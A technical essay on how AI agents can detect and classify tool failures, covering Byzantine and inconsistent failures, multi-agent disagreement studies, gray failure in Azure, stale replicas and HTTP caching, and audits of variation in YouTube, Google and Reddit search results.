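Other faults don't break the identity. Suppose the tumor filter also matches a passing sample labeled "tumor-adjacent". The API then counts three passing tumor samples and three passing others, which still add up to six. When Dip and colleagues ran the harness without a model on the six new kinds of fault, wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining errors came from results that passed the test.

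Checking the API's answers also can't show whether the agent sent the right request. Li and colleagues tested a car-search API that described its condition filter as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. The API correctly returned used cars, so there was no inconsistency to detect.

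In the worst case, the API's answers are false but consistent with one another. Dip and colleagues built an API that inflated every filtered count and adjusted its other replies to preserve the identity. SilentGuard caught at most 2.8% of the wrong counts. Only an independent source could have contradicted the API, so sending it more queries would not have helped.

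## Consistent and inconsistent failures across observers

*Consistency*, the third of the four viewpoints that Avižienis and colleagues list, applies only when a system has two or more users. A failure is *consistent* if all users perceive the same incorrect service. It is *inconsistent*, or *Byzantine*, if they perceive the incorrect service differently, and some may even perceive correct service. An agent that queries a server alone can't tell whether other users receive the same answers.

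Suppose it is −2 °C in Buffalo, and two road crews each have an agent that requests the temperature from the same weather server. The failure is consistent if both agents receive 28 °C. It is inconsistent if one receives 28 °C and the other receives either the correct −2 °C or a different wrong number, such as 15 °C. It is also inconsistent if one receives a wrong number and the other an error message.

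Users can get different answers without a failure. If the crews need the temperature to within one degree, −2 and −1 are both correct. The definition doesn't strictly cover one caller who repeats a query and gets two answers, because that caller is a single user.

Avižienis and colleagues give consistent failures as an example of what engineers may aim for in a fail-controlled system. Aiming for consistency makes sense when users have to coordinate. If one crew closes the north end of a bridge and the other leaves the south end open, drivers get stuck in the middle. When users act independently, an inconsistent failure may well do less harm, because some of them get the right answer.

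### The Byzantine generals problem

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, introduced the name with a story about an army that surrounds a city. (The generals were originally Albanian, until Jack Goldberg pointed out to Lamport that there were Albanians outside Albania who might object.) A commander sends each lieutenant an order, "attack" or "retreat". Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send any message to anyone. The loyal lieutenants need a procedure that guarantees two things:

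1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

Without the second condition the problem would be trivial, since everyone could simply always retreat.

The lieutenants can tell one another what they received, but a traitor can misreport an unsigned message. With three generals, a single traitor is enough to defeat any procedure. Consider what Lieutenant 1 sees in two situations:

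- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and truthfully reports "retreat".

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations. The second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack in the first situation, so Lieutenant 1 must also attack in the second. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, which violates the first condition. Further rounds of messages don't help if the traitor's later messages are consistent with the earlier ones.

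The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating *m* of the generals in the larger group. A single traitor among the three would control only *m* of the simulated generals, so the procedure would also work for three generals and one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with *m* traitors therefore takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

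That number is also enough. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three orders he has received. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two correct copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three orders, so they make the same choice (retreat, if there is no majority). With more traitors, the lieutenants repeat this exchange in further rounds, and the number of messages grows quickly, from 6 in the last round with four generals and one traitor to 120 in the last round with seven generals and two traitors.

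Signatures remove the bound on the number of traitors. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, a commander who sends two different orders leaves two signed copies as proof. The lieutenants exchange the copies and apply the same rule to them. Both solutions assume that a receiver can detect a missing message. This requires a known maximum delay, which internet tools usually lack.

### Failures without traitors

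Lamport and colleagues meant the story to describe computers. The commander is a unit, such as a radar, that supplies an input, and the lieutenants are processors that read it. A "traitor" is any component that malfunctions, for whatever reason.

Kevin Driscoll of Honeywell gives a physical example in his slides *Murphy Was an Optimist*. On May 13, 2008, while a Space Shuttle was taking on fuel for mission STS-124, one of its four control computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, only two still agreed. During troubleshooting, those two also began to disagree, so no two computers agreed.

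All four computers and the connections between them were healthy. The only fault was a cracked diode in a box that sent messages to all four over a shared data line. The diode acted as a capacitor, so the signal built up gradually at the start of each message. Some receivers could register the first bits and others could not, depending on their input thresholds and on how much signal the line had lost. Lamport and colleagues had warned 26 years earlier that connecting every processor to the same wire doesn't guarantee that they all receive the same input, because some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1.

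An earlier Shuttle incident of this kind happened more than 25 years before Driscoll's slides, fortunately in a laboratory. A technician had fitted a resistor of the wrong value at the end of a data line. The signal's reflections formed a standing wave, and the four computers split two against two.

Software can fail in the same way without an attacker. The Paper Trail's *Barbara Liskov's Turing Award, and Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2009) attributes many Byzantine failures to programming errors. It also mentions a several-hour outage of Amazon's S3 storage service, which began when a flipped bit corrupted a message that the servers were passing to one another.

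Driscoll uses the terms slightly differently from the 2004 taxonomy. In Driscoll's usage, a Byzantine *fault* "presents different symptoms to different observers", and a Byzantine *failure* is the resulting loss of agreement in the system. In the 2004 terms, the box with the cracked diode had already failed inconsistently when its receivers perceived different messages, whether or not the computers then reached agreement.

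### Who observes a tool

An AI agent may look like a tool's only user, but there are usually others. Four pairings are common:

| Observers | Example of an inconsistent failure | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parallel sub-agents | Three sub-agents look up the same laptop, and one receives a different price. | The agent that combines their reports |
| An agent and its human user | An airline's service shows the agent two free seats and shows the user a full flight. | The user |
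| An agent and a monitor | A monitor's test query returns −2 °C for Buffalo, while the agent receives 28 °C. | Whoever compares the two logs |
| Two customers of one API | An address service returns the right ZIP code to one shop and another city's to a second shop. | Usually only the provider |

The first pairing has become common. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on coordinating parallel agents, lists several products that run them, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Another, Kimi Agent Swarm, coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job.

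A monitor helps only if it makes its own queries. If it just reads a copy of the reply the agent received, it gets the same 28 °C and has nothing to compare it with.

Two models may also see different text because their harnesses process the same reply differently, for instance by shortening it. Comparing the replies as the server sent them would then show that the server did not cause the difference.

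### Three agents and one price

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, look up the same laptop at the same moment. The price tool is meant to give everyone the same price, but it returns $100 to A, $100 to B and $120 to C. Because the replies differ, at least one is wrong, and the failure is inconsistent. No agent can detect the failure from its own reply alone, because both prices are plausible.

If all three agents honestly report what they received, they all have the same list of prices, $100, $100 and $120, and can see from the mismatch that something failed. They can also agree on a price if they all apply the same rule to the list, such as taking the majority or the median, both of which give $100.

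The majority can agree on a wrong price. If the shop charges $120, the vote has rejected the only correct reply. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that their procedures guarantee only that all processors use the same input, so they recommend several separate devices for an important input. Voting on conclusions has the same weakness. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that most of a group may happen to reach the same wrong answer.

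Suppose B may misreport, perhaps because its model garbles a number in one of its messages. B tells A that it received $100 and tells C that it received $120. A counts two reports of $100, C counts two reports of $120, and they settle on different prices. C could tell A what B said, but A can't know whether B gave two different reports or C is misquoting B. A is in the same position as Lieutenant 1, and no further exchange among three agents can reliably resolve the ambiguity.

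By the 3*m* + 1 bound, coping with one misreporting agent takes four agents. Let D be a fourth agent that received $100. The agents now also tell one another what they heard from each of the others. A, C and D find that B reported 100, 120 and, say, 100 to them, so all three record B's report as 100. They treat every other report in the same way, and the three honest agents end up with identical lists. (The bound counts only the agents here. The tool supplies their starting values, and the procedure produces agreement whatever those values are.)

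Signatures would make this easier. If the tool signed each reply together with the query and the time, B couldn't alter a price when passing it on. Signed replies of $100 and $120 for the same moment would also prove that the tool had returned both.

Suppose the right price is $100 and the tool returns $120 to all three agents. This failure is consistent, so the agents can't detect it by comparing their results. Their agreement may even make them more confident, and adding a hundred more agents wouldn't help. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause *related*. Such faults tend to produce errors that a checker can't tell apart, and the resulting failures are *common-mode failures*. A second price service could reveal the error, unless it gets its data from the same supplier.

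In an experiment with teams of agents, recovery depended on having an unaffected source. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, corrupted the evidence that one agent passed to the next and added safeguards that checked the evidence and requested it again. In teams arranged as a chain, the safeguards rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none of 18 when it also affected the repeat deliveries. Teams with a second route to the final agent succeeded in all 18 runs even when the repeat deliveries were affected, but failed in all 18 when the fault reached both routes.

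### What agents do with conflicting reports

Comparing observers' notes can reveal a conflict only if the conflicting notes reach someone who compares them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 legal review tasks in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*. They created 73 conflicts across the document collections by changing a number in some places but not in others. Either a single agent read the documents and wrote a report, or a lead agent had to leave all the reading to workers, each with its own share of the documents.

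Together, the workers found both versions of a number more often than the single agent (68.7% of cases against 50.2%), but the final reports flagged fewer of the conflicts (13.2% against 16.2%). Most of the loss occurred when the workers reported back. They had collectively read 301 pairs of conflicting numbers, but passed on both numbers for only 106 of them. Each number looked unremarkable by itself, so a worker that had seen only one had little reason to mention it.

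The lead agents also missed conflicts that did reach them. The final report flagged 52 of 72 conflicts when a single worker had supplied both numbers, but 6 of 35 when the numbers came from different workers. The single agent flagged 33% of the first group and 29% of the second, so the conflicts between workers don't seem to have been much harder in themselves. The samples are small, though, and the conflicts were in documents rather than in a tool's replies. Sub-agents that each receive one plausible price would probably do no better, because they have no more reason to suspect a conflict.

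When Zhang and colleagues let the lead agent read documents itself and assign overlapping shares of them to sub-agents, the reports flagged 24.2% of conflicts, the best result of the three arrangements. Some overlap therefore seems worth the duplicated work when contradictions matter, although two of the three models used sub-agents in fewer than half of these runs.

A lead agent that notices a conflict may still resolve it badly. *PARSER* (2026), which studies agents that divide up long documents, gives one example of a conflict handled well and one of a conflict handled badly. In the first, the lead agent kept both conflicting candidates and sent further queries about them. In the second, it accepted a short, direct answer although another sub-agent had returned evidence against it.

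Instructions can make such mistakes more likely. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes an agent that combines the work of several others. Its prompt includes the rule "Tool results are ground truth; agent reasoning is not." and adds that a majority alone is not sufficient. The rule is a sensible precaution against agents that misread their evidence, but if the price tool returned $100 to one agent and $120 to another, both prices would count as ground truth. The prompt also instructs the agent to determine which observation was correct, but the agents' records may contain no evidence for deciding this.

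Agents can fail to agree even when none of them is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 non-faulty agents different starting numbers and asked them to settle on one. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, with a rate of 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B. Most failed runs ended because the group ran out of time. With Qwen3-14B, merely mentioning the possibility of malicious agents in the prompt lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

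In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), 15 honest agents tried to agree on a number while malicious agents tried to stop them. The honest agents often failed even when there were enough of them to satisfy the 3*m* + 1 bound, because the bound guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists, and agents may not follow it. Anand and Pappas then added a simple filter in code that removed the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals before each agent saw them, and agreement rose to about 100%. With *f* set to 6 and no malicious agents, it rose from 60% to 100%.

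Applied to the three prices with *f* = 1, the filter leaves $100. It would do the same if $120 were correct, so it too produces agreement without ensuring that the agreed price is right. The experiment was also an easy test of the filter, because the malicious agents proposed extreme values, which it was certain to remove.

Both experiments used small models, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do. Both also required a malicious agent to send everyone the same message, which excludes the two-faced reports that make the 3*m* + 1 bound necessary. In any case, there is little reason to rely on negotiation to compare a tool's replies. A harness with access to all the replies can compare them directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agents report accurately.

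### Gray failure

Observers can also disagree about whether a service is working at all. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In their model, an *app* is anything that uses the system, including a person. The *observer* is the part of the system that checks its health, and its findings trigger repairs. A *gray failure* occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. That is one of four possible combinations:

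| | The app sees no problem | The app sees a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The observer sees no problem** | No failure, or a minor fault that has no visible effect yet | Gray failure |
| **The observer sees a problem** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Failure that both see, such as a crash |

In one kind of Azure incident, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) lost their network connections, for example because of a faulty driver. The software that detected failures relied on *heartbeats*, regular messages that confirm that a machine is running. A program on the physical host collected these locally and forwarded them, so they bypassed the virtual machine's broken connection. The software therefore classified the machine as healthy, and no one acted on the fault until a customer complained.

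An agent's tools can fail in the same way. If a weather server's health check tests only whether the server responds, the check will pass even if every temperature request fails. A better check would request the temperature in a city where the answer is known. Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which approximates what apps encounter. However, too many test queries can burden an already degraded system.

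Parallel calls make it more likely that a job will run into such a problem. Suppose that *n* interchangeable servers share the calls at random and one of them is faulty. A job that makes *k* calls then reaches the faulty server with probability

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*k*.

If one of four servers is faulty, a single call has a 25% chance of reaching it, and ten calls have a 94% chance of reaching it at least once. Huang and colleagues apply the same calculation to network switches to explain why adding spare switches can make a service less reliable. Each extra switch is one more that might be faulty, and a large job depends on nearly all of them.

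A failure can be gray or inconsistent without being both. In the price example, each agent received a quick, plausible reply and had no reason to doubt the tool. The agents had different information about the price, but not about the tool's health. In the Azure incidents, every program on an affected machine may have found the same dead connection. If so, the failure was consistent, because all users encountered the same failure. The manager's different reading doesn't change this, since the manager is part of the system rather than a user. However, a monitor that sends test queries through the tool's ordinary interface counts as a user.

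The table also sorts failures by what people and programs notice, which can differ from what actually happened. If all three agents receive a price of $120 for a $100 laptop and nobody suspects an error, the case belongs in the top left cell. Huang and colleagues describe that cell as no failure, but under the 2004 definitions the case is an unsignaled, consistent content failure.

Voting can make a hidden fault last longer. If three agents always adopt the majority price, the laptop order goes through and nobody repairs the server that returned a different price. One reason Huang and colleagues give for detecting gray failures rather than only masking them is that faulty parts can accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate. A harness that takes the majority price should therefore also record the disagreement.

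### Answers that are meant to differ

Sometimes users receive different answers from a tool that is working properly. C's $120 might include a sales tax that doesn't apply where A and B are, or A and B might use an account with a discount. GitHub's search likewise leaves out repositories the caller isn't allowed to read.

In such cases, each user *i* has a separate set of correct values, *V*ᵢ. The content is correct if every user receives a value from their own set, even if no two values match. Giving users identical answers can then be a failure. For example, if GitHub returned the same private files to a stranger as to their owner, it would violate confidentiality, which Avižienis and colleagues define as "the absence of unauthorized disclosure of information".

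When observers get different answers, it is worth repeating the queries at the same time with the same account, location and currency before treating the difference as a failure. If the answers still differ, those settings can't explain the difference. If they now match, one of the settings probably caused it, but that doesn't prove anyone intended it. A faulty tax table would also make prices depend on location. Tools could save users some of this work by returning the region, currency and account type with the price.

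People may disagree about what a tool is for. If a shop deliberately charges some customers more, those customers may object, but the pricing tool is still doing what the shop intends. Rules about permissions can also be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a partial specification, which can contain faults like any other specification.

An agent and the person it works for can also get different results from the same search because their permissions differ. Suppose a company gives its agent an account that can't open the finance folder. An employee who can open the folder asks the agent for all contracts with a supplier, and the agent's list leaves out the two stored there. The search tool returned the right results for the agent's account. If the company meant the agent to see everything the employee can see, the fault is in how it set up that account.

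## Stale and differing answers from a search API

A search API usually runs on several servers, each with its own copy of the data, called a replica. Updates reach the replicas at different times, so two callers can send the same query at the same moment and get different answers. Some of these answers may be *stale*, meaning they were once correct but no longer are.

Suppose a software project's current version is 4.1 until 12:00, 4.2 until 14:00, and 4.3 from then on. At 15:00, three agents ask a search API for the current version, and each query reaches a different replica:

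| Agent | Replica's lag | Data as of | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 minutes | 14:55 | 4.3 |
| B | 2.5 hours | 12:30 | 4.2 |
| C | 4 hours | 11:00 | 4.1 |

All three answers arrive within a second, and none comes with a warning.

### Classifying the three answers

If the API's function is to return the current version, A gets correct service, and the answers to B and C are content failures. The failure is unsignaled because the API gives no warning, and inconsistent because A, B and C get different answers. It could also be severe, since if version 4.3 closes a security hole and C is checking whether a server needs an update, the server may stay open to attack.

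A replica's lag causes a failure only if the version has changed during that time. On this day, A's replica gives wrong answers for ten minutes in total, five after each release. B's replica is wrong from 12:00 to 16:30, and C's from 12:00 to 18:00.

The classification also depends on the time of the query. At 12:03 all three replicas still return 4.1, so the failure is consistent and the agents can't discover it by comparing answers. At 14:03, A gets 4.2 while B and C get 4.1, so all three are wrong but their answers differ. After 18:00 all three get 4.3 and there is no failure, although the replicas lag as much as before.

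Other facts about the API would change the verdicts at 15:00:

| Added fact | Failures | Warning | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Content, for B and C | None | Inconsistent |
| The API promises data at most three hours old | Content, for C only | None | Inconsistent |
| The API promises data at most six hours old | None | – | – |
| Each answer has an "as of" time | Content, for B and C | Disputable | Inconsistent |
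| One agent makes all three calls | Content, for two of the calls | None | Not applicable |
| The API's function is to send out each new version | Timing, for B and C | None | Inconsistent |

With a three-hour limit, the data must date from 12:00 or later, so both 4.2 and 4.3 count as correct. With a one-hour limit, only 4.3 would count, because it has been the only current version since 14:00.

A promise in the documentation doesn't always settle whether a stale answer is a failure, because the 2004 taxonomy defines failures by function. If a company advertises its API as a source of current versions and mentions a six-hour lag only in a footnote, C's user can fairly argue that the footnote is a fault in the specification. A promise can also be stricter than the user needs. At 20:00, C's replica returns 4.3 from data that is four hours old, which breaks a one-hour limit but does no harm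 to someone who wanted only the version number.

### Is staleness a content failure or a timing failure?

The answers to B and C arrived within a second, so their timing was correct. If an answer may take up to ten seconds, 4.3 is the only correct value throughout that time, so an answer of 4.1 is a content failure.

An answer can't be due before it is requested. C didn't send its request until 15:00, so the 4.1 it received wasn't three hours late, even though 4.1 had been correct until 12:00.

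The objection is stronger if the API is meant to send each new version to its subscribers within, say, ten minutes of the release. B's replica then sends the announcement of 4.3 at 16:30 instead of by 14:10. The announcement is still true, so this is purely a timing failure. The announcement of 4.2 reaches B at 14:30, half an hour after 4.3 replaced it, so it is wrong as well as late if it reads "the current version is 4.2" rather than "4.2 was released at 12:00".

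Powell offers some support for treating staleness as a matter of content. The slides place the data's creation time in the value domain, as metadata alongside its sender and originator. They give only the list, without an example, but the idea is easy to apply. Let a reply contain a value *v* and a creation time *c*, and let it arrive at time *t*. If the API promises data no older than *L*, the reply is correct when two conditions hold:

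1. *v* was the current version at time *c*.
2. *t* − *c* ≤ *L*.

With a limit of one hour, "4.1, as of 11:00" meets the first condition but not the second. If the replica instead labels the answer "4.1, as of 14:55", the first condition fails, because the label is false. That is a value failure in Powell's scheme, and it would be one even if nobody cared about the data's age. (A reply can also break the second condition by spending too long on the way, and then the failure really is one of timing.)

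Both labels can be right at different interfaces. C's replica receives its data from a main database. The update to 4.3 is due at about 14:00 but reaches the replica at 18:00, which is a timing failure in whatever copies the updates. The delay leaves an old version number in the replica, which is an error in the 2004 sense, and the error becomes a content failure when C queries the replica. For someone who calls a search API, staleness is therefore a content failure, usually caused by a timing failure. A harness can't catch it with a timeout, because a timeout detects only late or missing replies.

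### How HTTP measures age

Old data can come from *caches* as well as replicas. Caches store replies and reuse them for later requests, and many replies on the web come from them. *HTTP Caching*, by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, sets out the current rules for caches in HTTP, the protocol that web servers and their clients use. Under these rules, a stored reply is *fresh* until its age exceeds its freshness lifetime, and *stale* after that. The original server normally sets the lifetime, on the assumption that the content is unlikely to change before the lifetime ends.

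In HTTP, a "stale" reply has expired but may still be correct. If a cache stores "4.1" at 11:00 with a six-hour lifetime, the reply counts as fresh until 17:00, even if the correct answer changes at 12:00. If a cache stores "4.3" at 14:55 with a one-minute lifetime, the reply is stale at 15:00, even if "4.3" is still correct.

When the server sets no lifetime, the cache may estimate one, typically 10% of the time since the content last changed. Suppose the page with the version number had last changed 50 hours before the cache stored it at 11:00. The cache can then treat it as fresh for five hours and return 4.1 to C at 15:00 without contacting the server.

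A cache that reuses a reply in this way must add an `Age` header with the estimated number of seconds since the original server generated the reply or last confirmed that it was still valid. For a reply from 11:00 that a cache reuses at 15:00, the number is 14,400. If the header is present, the server did not generate or confirm the reply for this request, but a cache may have reused the reply even if the header is missing.

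`Age` would not have helped C in the original example. It counts from when the server generates the reply, and the replica itself generated this one at 15:00, from data that was four hours old. `Age` would therefore have been close to zero or missing. Only an "as of" time taken from the data would have revealed the lag.

A client can ask for a reply that is at most 60 seconds old, but caches may ignore the request. They must follow the server's instructions, including `must-revalidate`, which forbids a cache to reuse an expired reply until the server has confirmed it. If the cache can't reach the server, it must return an error, normally status 504. Without such an instruction, it may send the expired reply, so the instruction replaces a possible unsignaled content failure with a signaled failure. Fielding and colleagues reserve `must-revalidate` for cases where an unconfirmed reply could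 cause incorrect operation, "such as a silently unexecuted financial transaction". It doesn't stop a cache from sending a reply that is wrong but hasn't expired, like the six-hour copy of "4.1".

Caches also affect consistency. A shared cache may give many users the same wrong reply. Private caches may hold replies from different times, so their users may get different answers.

The rules don't cover what an application does with data after receiving it. Suppose A reads "4.3" at 15:00 and acts on it at 17:00, after the project has released 4.4. The API returned the correct version, but that answer went stale in A's own context, and A should have queried the API again.

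### Does a timestamp count as a warning?

If every reply includes the time of its data, C receives "4.1, as of 11:00". The timestamp makes the failure easier to detect, but it isn't a signal in the sense used by Avižienis and colleagues, who trace signals to mechanisms that check whether the delivered service is correct. The API in this example attaches a time to every reply, including A's, without checking any of them. C has to compare the timestamp with the clock and decide whether four hours is too old.

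If people use an API to find the current version, an outdated answer of 4.1 is arguably still a failure, even when the API correctly says that 4.1 was current at 11:00. Otherwise the API could never fail as long as it dated its answers correctly, even if its data were three years old. It makes sense not to count the same answer as a failure for an archive, whose function is to report what it knew at a given time.

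HTTP used to have a signal for expired replies. In the 2014 version of the caching standard, the HTTP Working Group defined a `Warning` header with several codes, including 110, "Response is Stale", and 111, "Revalidation Failed". A cache was supposed to add code 110 whenever it sent an expired reply, but this required checking only whether the reply had expired, not whether it was correct. The warning would have appeared on the expired copy of "4.3", which was correct, but not on the unexpired copy of "4.1", which was wrong.

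Fielding and colleagues dropped HTTP's `Warning` header in 2022 because caches rarely added it, programs rarely showed it to users, and clients could work out much of the same information from other headers, such as `Age`. Under the new standard, clients have to check for themselves whether a response is stale.

An agent may have trouble doing that check. A language model has no clock, so the harness has to supply the current time. HTTP requires a cache without a clock to confirm stored replies with the server every time it uses them. The same rule would be sensible for an agent without a clock. The `Age` header, like an HTTP status, reaches the model only if the program that made the request passes it on.

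Even an agent that knows both times can't tell from them whether 4.1 is outdated, only how likely that is. If releases come at random and on average every *m* hours, the probability that at least one has come out in the last *a* hours is

1 − e^(−*a*/*m*).

A four-hour-old answer has about a 0.6% chance of being outdated if the project releases a version every 30 days on average, and a 33% chance if it releases one every ten hours. A server could compare the age of its data with the project's average release interval and add a warning when the data is too old. The warning would be a signal, though often a false alarm.

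Timestamps are more useful when agents compare their answers. Without them, A, B and C can see that at least two of the three answers are wrong, but no answer has a majority, and the median, 4.2, is wrong. Taking the highest version number works here, but it would fail if the project withdrew 4.3 and went back to 4.2. With timestamps, the agents can use the answer with the newest data. HTTP similarly requires a cache that holds several suitable responses to use the most recent one. The newest answer can still be wrong, as it would be at 12:03.

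### One caller who gets several answers

Now suppose a single agent sends the query three times within a minute and gets 4.3, 4.2 and 4.1. The taxonomy's consistency viewpoint doesn't cover a single caller, so persistence and database guarantees describe the problem better.

Whether the failure persists depends on how the API assigns calls to replicas. If each call goes to one of the three at random, the failure is intermittent, and at 15:00 an average of two calls in three return an old version. Two successive calls return different versions with a probability of 2/3, so repeating the query is a decent check. If the API always sends this agent to the slowest replica, every call fails until 18:00, when the failure clears by itself. Repeating the query a minute later would not reveal the failure.

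A difference between two calls is not always a failure, because the right answer may have changed in between. An agent that asks at 13:59 and again at 14:01 should get 4.2 and then 4.3. A guarantee called *monotonic reads* rules out the reverse order. Jepsen's *Monotonic Reads*, a reference page from a project that tests databases, defines it for a single process (a running program). If the process reads twice, the second read can't return a state from before the writes that the first read reflected.

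Getting 4.3 and then 4.2 violates monotonic reads. If each call goes to a random replica, the version number falls between two successive calls with a probability of 1/3. Getting 4.1 three times does not violate the guarantee, even though all three answers are wrong. A familiar violation is a calendar program that refreshes from different servers, so that a new meeting appears, disappears and comes back.

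Jepsen's *Read Your Writes* defines *read-your-writes* as a guarantee that a caller's write is visible to every later read in the same session. A search API breaks this guarantee if an agent publishes version 4.4, searches for the current version and gets 4.3. Grapevine, an early replicated system for mail and logins, sometimes rejected a user's new password because the login reached a server that had not yet received the change.

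Mansoor and colleagues simulated the same problem, delayed visibility, as one of their failure modes. Their check for whether an action has taken effect can return true, false or "unknown", and they warn that an overly strict check could lead to needless retries.

Neither guarantee applies across processes. If one sub-agent publishes 4.4 and another searches for it, the service can meet both guarantees and still return 4.3 to the second. It can also give A 4.3 and C 4.1 without violating monotonic reads. HTTP caches have a similar limit. When a client changes a page, each cache that the request passes through must discard its stored copy or mark it invalid, but caches elsewhere may keep the old one.

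A service can provide monotonic reads if it accepts staler answers. Bailis's *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* describes a method in which reads return a write only once every server has it. Callers can then move between servers without getting older data than they have already seen. In the version example, the slowest replica doesn't receive 4.2 until 16:00, so at 15:00 all three replicas would return 4.1. The failure would become consistent, and A would get a wrong answer too.

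Bailis also explains that read-your-writes is harder to provide when the network fails. Suppose an agent publishes 4.4 on one server and then loses its connection to that server. Another server that hasn't received 4.4 can either return 4.3, which breaks the guarantee, or give no answer. According to Jepsen, all the servers can keep answering without breaking the guarantee only if clients never change servers.

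A harness could therefore send all of an agent's calls to the same server, if the API allows it. It could also remember the newest version it has received and reject anything older. Both methods prevent the agent from getting an older answer after a newer one. But an agent that always uses C's replica will get consistent, wrong answers for most of the afternoon.

### How much real search services vary

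Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, measured how much the results of YouTube's search API change over time. The study covered six topics, including Brexit, the 2014 World Cup and the Higgs boson. For each topic, Efstratiou searched a 28-day period around a key date, one hour at a time, which took 4,032 queries for all six. Efstratiou repeated these queries every five days from February 9 to April 30, 2025, and collected 16 snapshots, with one date lost to a technical problem.

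The queries covered fixed periods in the past, so a perfect search would have returned nearly the same videos every time. Instead, the overlap with the first snapshot fell steadily for most topics, to a Jaccard similarity as low as about 0.3. The *Jaccard similarity* of two sets is the number of items in both divided by the number of items in at least one. If each snapshot has *n* videos and *s* of them are in both, then

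*J* = *s* / (2*n* − *s*), so *s*/*n* = 2*J* / (1 + *J*).

With *J* = 0.3, this is 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Two lists of 500 videos would have about 231 in common.

Efstratiou concludes that the API draws a sample that depends partly on the date of the request. Deleted videos can't explain the changes between snapshots, because later snapshots also contained old videos that earlier ones had missed. The limit of 50 results per page can't explain them either, because no hour returned more than 31. Replica lag is an unlikely cause, because a delay of hours or even days would hardly affect a search for videos from 2014. Videos that were present or missing in previous snapshots were likely to remain so in the next. Results were by far the most stable for the Higgs boson, which was also by far the smallest topic.

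A program that checked only the number of videos would have missed these problems, because the API returned about 560 Brexit videos on average, with a standard deviation of only 22. An ordinary user would also find it hard to repeat the test, because the default quota allows 100 searches a day and a single snapshot would take 40 days.

This audit measured how answers to repeated calls changed over time. It didn't compare answers between clients, so it can't show whether YouTube's failures, if they are failures, are consistent in the 2004 sense. Testing that would require several clients to send the same query at the same moment.

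Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. They ran each of 100 queries twice at the same time, with the same device type and location, on ordinary Google search and on AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. They also ran each query twice on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model with access to search. The average similarity between the sources from the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

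Using different locations barely affected how similar the results were, but when one run imitated a phone and the other a desktop computer, the similarity fell to 0.69 for ordinary search and 0.55 for AI Overviews. These differences may be intentional, since Google may expect people on phones to want different things. Differences between identical simultaneous runs are harder to explain this way.

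Small changes in wording also affected the results. Grossman and colleagues made edits such as changing "what is" to "what's" or removing a question mark. They compared the results by rank-biased overlap, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to the top of the list. For AI Overviews, the overlap fell from 0.69 between identical queries to 0.49 after such an edit. For ordinary search, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74. This matters for parallel agents because they normally write their own queries and seldom choose exactly the same words.

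Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit discussions, can use different sources when the same query is repeated. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) reports an audit of 10,000 queries, each run three times about five hours apart. For questions from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs had identical sources. The other pairs usually had little in common, with a median similarity of 0.26. For small communities, only 24.6% of pairs were identical.

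Nearly all the variation came from the choice of sources. The text was nearly identical in 90% of pairs from large communities when the sources were identical, but only once in 8,657 pairs when they differed. A cache that sometimes replayed a stored answer would produce a similar pattern, although Goyal and colleagues report that the system answers each query afresh. They kept the runs close together to limit the effect of new posts. Five hours may still be enough for some new comments to matter, so the audit doesn't completely separate random variation from real change.

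| Service | Time between runs | Similarity of results (Jaccard) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube search API | Up to 12 weeks | As low as about 0.3 |
| Google search | None | 0.78 (mean) |
| Google AI Overviews | None | 0.66 (mean) |
| Reddit Answers, large communities | About 5 hours | 0.60 (median) |
| Reddit Answers, small communities | About 5 hours | 0.43 (median) |

The rows use different queries and different summary figures, so they don't rank the services.

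### When variation is a failure

Two different answers prove a failure only if they can't both be correct. Only one version of the software is current at 15:00, so at least two of the three agents have a wrong answer. But a request for ten useful articles about heart disease has many correct answers, so two agents can get entirely different lists without any failure. Low similarity between answers in an audit therefore doesn't measure the failure rate.

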